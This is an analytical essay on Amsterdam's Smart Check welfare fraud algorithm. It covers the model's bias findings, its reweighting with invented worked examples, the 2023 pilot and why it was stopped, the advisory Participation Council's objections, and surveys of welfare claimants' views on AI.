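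Amsterdam did much of what Sloane's column recommends and let outsiders examine the result. But the city wasn't testing the column, which appeared three years after the project started, and nobody built a second version without consultation for comparison. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, gives the fullest account. Privacy law kept the journalists from seeing individual applicants' records, so they designed tests that the city ran for them. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results.

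### How Smart Check chose applications

Normally, a caseworker reads each application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait for money. According to a city policy adviser, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first selection so that investigators could look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

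The model calculated a risk score from 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided details such as postcodes that can indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity. They used an "explainable boosting machine", which essentially adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so an official can see what raised a score. The tax office's staff could not do this with the childcare model.

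*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, says that one enforcement employee would check a flag, a second would investigate, and someone from another department would decide on the benefit.

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which meant it could learn any prejudice that had influenced those investigations. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people, so problems were far more common in the training data than among ordinary applicants.

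### What the first test found

In May 2022, the month Sloane's column appeared, the city's analysts tested the first version of the model on recent applications. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

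The city then also checked its caseworkers for bias, which governments rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

How unfair the model looks depends on the measure. The city divided the number of wrongful flags in each group by the group's total size, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, Lighthouse Reports puts the rates at 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. But among the people the model flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch, which looks like a bias against Dutch applicants.

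Innocent applicants would probably care most about a third number, their chance of being flagged by the model. That chance was 43.9% for non-Dutch applicants, about 70% higher than the 25.9% for Dutch applicants. The gap looked smaller on the city's measure because it also counted people whose applications did need investigating, who made up a larger share of the non-Dutch group.

### How reweighting works

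The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases influenced the model more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city investigated 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants and found serious errors in 40 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. A model trained on these cases may give applicants higher risk scores for traits associated with a non-Western nationality, even if its data do not include nationality.

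If errors had nothing to do with nationality, each group would have 50 cases with errors and 50 without. A standard formula divides this expected number by the actual one to get the weight of each case:

- Western, with errors: 50/40 = 1.25
- Western, without errors: 50/60 ≈ 0.83
- Non-Western, with errors: 50/60 ≈ 0.83
- Non-Western, without errors: 50/40 = 1.25

In the weighted data, half of each group has errors, so guessing someone's nationality no longer helps the model predict them.

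Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions. On the test data, the model then wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model was still biased against men. It had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew.

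A second invented example shows how this can happen. Each group has 100 applicants, and the numbers are wrongful flags.

| Group | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Western, no children | 8 | 8 |
| Western, with children | 12 | 22 |
| Non-Western, no children | 18 | 10 |
| Non-Western, with children | 22 | 20 |

Before the correction, the model wrongly flags 20 Western and 40 non-Western applicants. Afterwards it wrongly flags 30 of each, so the gap by nationality is gone. But it also wrongly flags 42 parents, up from 34, and 18 people without children, down from 26, so the gap between those two groups triples. This could happen if the retrained model relied less on data associated with nationality and more on data associated with having children.

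A developer could correct for parenthood as well, but Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that unfairness could persist for groups defined by a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. There are too many of these groups to test them all. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 groups, and Amsterdam's pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

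Reweighting also widened the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong. A model can avoid this kind of trade-off even when the groups' true error rates differ, although Lighthouse Reports calls it mathematically guaranteed in that case. For example, a model could flag 30% of each group and be wrong about a third of the flags in each. It would then miss a larger share of the errors in the group that made more of them. A city can therefore choose which inequality to accept, and that choice is political as well as technical.

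### What happened with real applicants

The city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Accounts differ on the dates, but all include June and July. This time, the flags had consequences for applicants.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The journalists found that it also wrongly flagged people with children more often, a bias the city had not examined. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had built the model to flag fewer people for investigation, but it flagged more than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed attention.

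Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrongful flags, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is unclear how directly the model could be compared with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the old selection entirely, which ruled out such a comparison. The Algorithm Register entry fits the Lighthouse account better, because it describes staff checking the model's label afterwards. The journalists' finding of more investigations is probably more reliable, because they published the aggregate data behind it. However, these data came from the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

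The excess of flags probably arose because the training cases led the model to overestimate the risk of problems, and the city could have raised the cut-off score to compensate. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and a higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed it.

Chance may have played a part. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged 98 of them. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would appear in about 15% of such pilots. In a pilot twice as large, with twice as many wrongful flags, the figure would be only about 4%. A few months of data might therefore have left the city unsure.

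The project ended because of that uncertainty. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

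The city then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that this was also a decision. A city that requires certainty that a method does not discriminate can't rely on its caseworkers either. By June 2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process. We can't tell from one short pilot whether another year of work would have produced a fairer model, but the city had no good reason to treat the old method as safe.

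### Advice the city could ignore

The Participation Council, an official advisory body that represented benefit recipients, had told the city to stop 20 months before it did. The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for clients of the city's welfare and sheltered-work schemes, and the rest were for organisations that represented them. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015), the city's ordinance on the council, members could give advice even if officials had not asked for it. The city executive had to weigh this advice explicitly but could reject it.

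Officials presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021, explaining the model's purpose, data and bias analysis and answering questions. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the project because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered it "disproportionate" to process so much personal data when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, and objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

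The developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and reduced the number of variables overall. They then continued with the project, but the council stopped taking part in its development.

Open Research Amsterdam considers this a success for citizen participation, because the advice changed the model and the concerns that eventually ended the project resembled the council's. The first reason is fair, but the second gives the consultation too much credit, since the alderman stopped Smart Check after a disappointing pilot, not when the council objected. This was what Sloane's participation paper calls participation as consultation, because the city accepted advice that helped it build the algorithm but rejected the advice not to build it.

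The city gave the council detailed information and made real changes, so it would be too harsh to call this participation-washing. But de Koning doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. If he was right, and the city was determined to run the pilot anyway, the consultation could only have changed the details.

A right to refuse would have spared applicants the live test and saved some of the money. It would also probably have ended the project before the city measured its caseworkers' bias. Council member Anke van der Vliet, a long-time advocate for women on welfare, was unimpressed by the finding of bias, saying the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with low benefits, the duty to report every change in circumstances, and officials' distrust of claimants. De Zwart asked why the city didn't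 build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

Amsterdam's elected council had no say before the pilot. Its members learned of the plan in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to begin, and Green Party member Elisabeth IJmker said they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city could have required them to hear the Participation Council's objections and vote before the model was tested on anyone. That would have given the objections a chance to stop the project without giving the Participation Council, an unelected body of 15 people, a veto over city policy, which there are good arguments against.

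The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's decision (2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members and more administrative support. Like the old council, it can only advise. Former members cannot join because the city wants to give other people a turn, so the new council lacks the people who had spent months questioning officials about the algorithm.

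### Can officials guess what claimants want?

A city without such a council might ask its officials to imagine what benefit recipients would accept. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people do this, using three online surveys with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

The first survey had 987 American participants, representative of the population in age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% received welfare. They considered 36 versions of an AI system that handled claims one to six weeks faster than public servants but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more of them. For each version, they rated which they preferred on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants answered for themselves, while others answered from the perspective of the other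 group, with welfare recipients answering as non-recipients and vice versa.

On average, participants accepted a 2.4-percentage-point increase in wrongful rejections for each week saved. But claimants scored the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use it by 6.4 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

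The second survey had 1,462 British participants, nearly half of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The researchers paid a small bonus for each accurate guess about the other group. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, whereas claimants' guesses about non-claimants were accurate on average. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had once received benefits themselves did not guess detectably better. Officials who rely on empathy or their own past experience of benefits may therefore misjudge claimants' willingness too.

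The researchers also told some British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. This did not significantly affect their preferences, although the Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), says it slightly increased trust.

In the third survey, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI systems. Speed mattered about half as much to claimants as to non-claimants, and the largest losses of accuracy mattered slightly less. So claimants may not have been more reluctant in the first two surveys because they feared mistakes more. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. The third survey is weaker evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Claimants misjudged how much accuracy mattered to non-claimants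 by 8 points, about as much as non-claimants misjudged how much speed mattered to claimants.

The surveys support asking claimants directly, but they don't show that doing so leads to a fairer system. On average, claimants were only around six points less willing to use AI than non-claimants on a 100-point scale, so many claimants must have been more willing than many non-claimants. None of the surveys sampled the Dutch population, and the systems were hypothetical.

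The Max Planck Society uses Smart Check to introduce the research, but the surveys were about a different trade-off. Participants considered systems that decided claims faster and were at best as accurate as public servants. Amsterdam promised its welfare applicants fewer needless investigations and better accuracy. The surveys therefore don't show whether claimants would have accepted Smart Check if Amsterdam had kept that promise. The Participation Council opposed Smart Check, and better accuracy alone would not have removed its objections.
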